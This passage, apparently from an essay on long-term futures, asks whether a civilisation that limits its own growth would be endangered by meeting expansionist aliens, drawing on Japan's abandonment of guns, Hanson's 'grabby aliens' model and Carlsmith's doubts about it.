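### Meeting a society that never limited itself

While Japan was largely isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government began to rearm. *AGI and Lock-in* uses the case to show how outsiders can upset a stable arrangement. A civilisation that limited its own growth might similarly meet aliens that hadn't. When an audience member raised this possibility, Carlsmith accepted that such a civilisation would either lose to fully grown power-maximisers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them.

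How much this matters depends on whether aliens exist. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three co-authors, assumes that life has to pass through several very unlikely steps before it reaches our level. The chance of completing them rises steeply with the time available. If there are six steps, a planet with twice as much time is 64 times as likely to complete them. Most advanced life should therefore appear late, on planets that last much longer than ours. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that over 99% of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

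Their explanation for why humans are so early is that a civilisation has to appear before others have taken the space. "Loud" or "grabby" civilisations spread through space and visibly change the regions they occupy, and no new civilisation can arise there afterwards. According to the Grabby Aliens website, there is about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, and they expand at more than half the speed of light. On these estimates, humans might first encounter one in about a billion years.

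They infer the speed from the fact that we don't see any expanding civilisations. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, we could see it for only about 10 million years, so we are less likely to be living in that interval.

Carlsmith finds this reasoning "very fancy" and prefers a simpler explanation for the empty sky, that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely big. He guesses that nobody else is close enough for us ever to meet. Rare life doesn't by itself explain why we are early, but we may not be early if long-lived planets are seldom habitable. The reasoning also estimates how common loud civilisations are by treating our own date as a random sample of the dates when they appear, although we are not a loud civilisation and may never become one.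 Carlsmith's view needs fewer assumptions, but the evidence doesn't rule out either explanation.

Even if Hanson and his co-authors are right, the prospect of meeting aliens is a reason to oppose only some limits on competition. Suppose we and a civilisation a billion light years away set out at the same time and at the same speed, close to that of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we meet halfway. If we first spend 10,000 years deciding what we want, the border moves about 5,000 light years towards us, and we lose 0.001% of the distance we would have covered. A permanent ban on space settlement, however, would leave the aliens everything they could reach.

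A ban on creating locust-like agents would put us at almost no disadvantage in such a meeting, because it wouldn't slow our probes or weaken our defences. Permanent limits on weapons or technology would be more dangerous, as they were for Japan. But a civilisation that kept the ability to rearm might have time to do so. Even 10 million years' warning would be enough to build weapons, though it would be too late to claim the galaxies the aliens had already taken.
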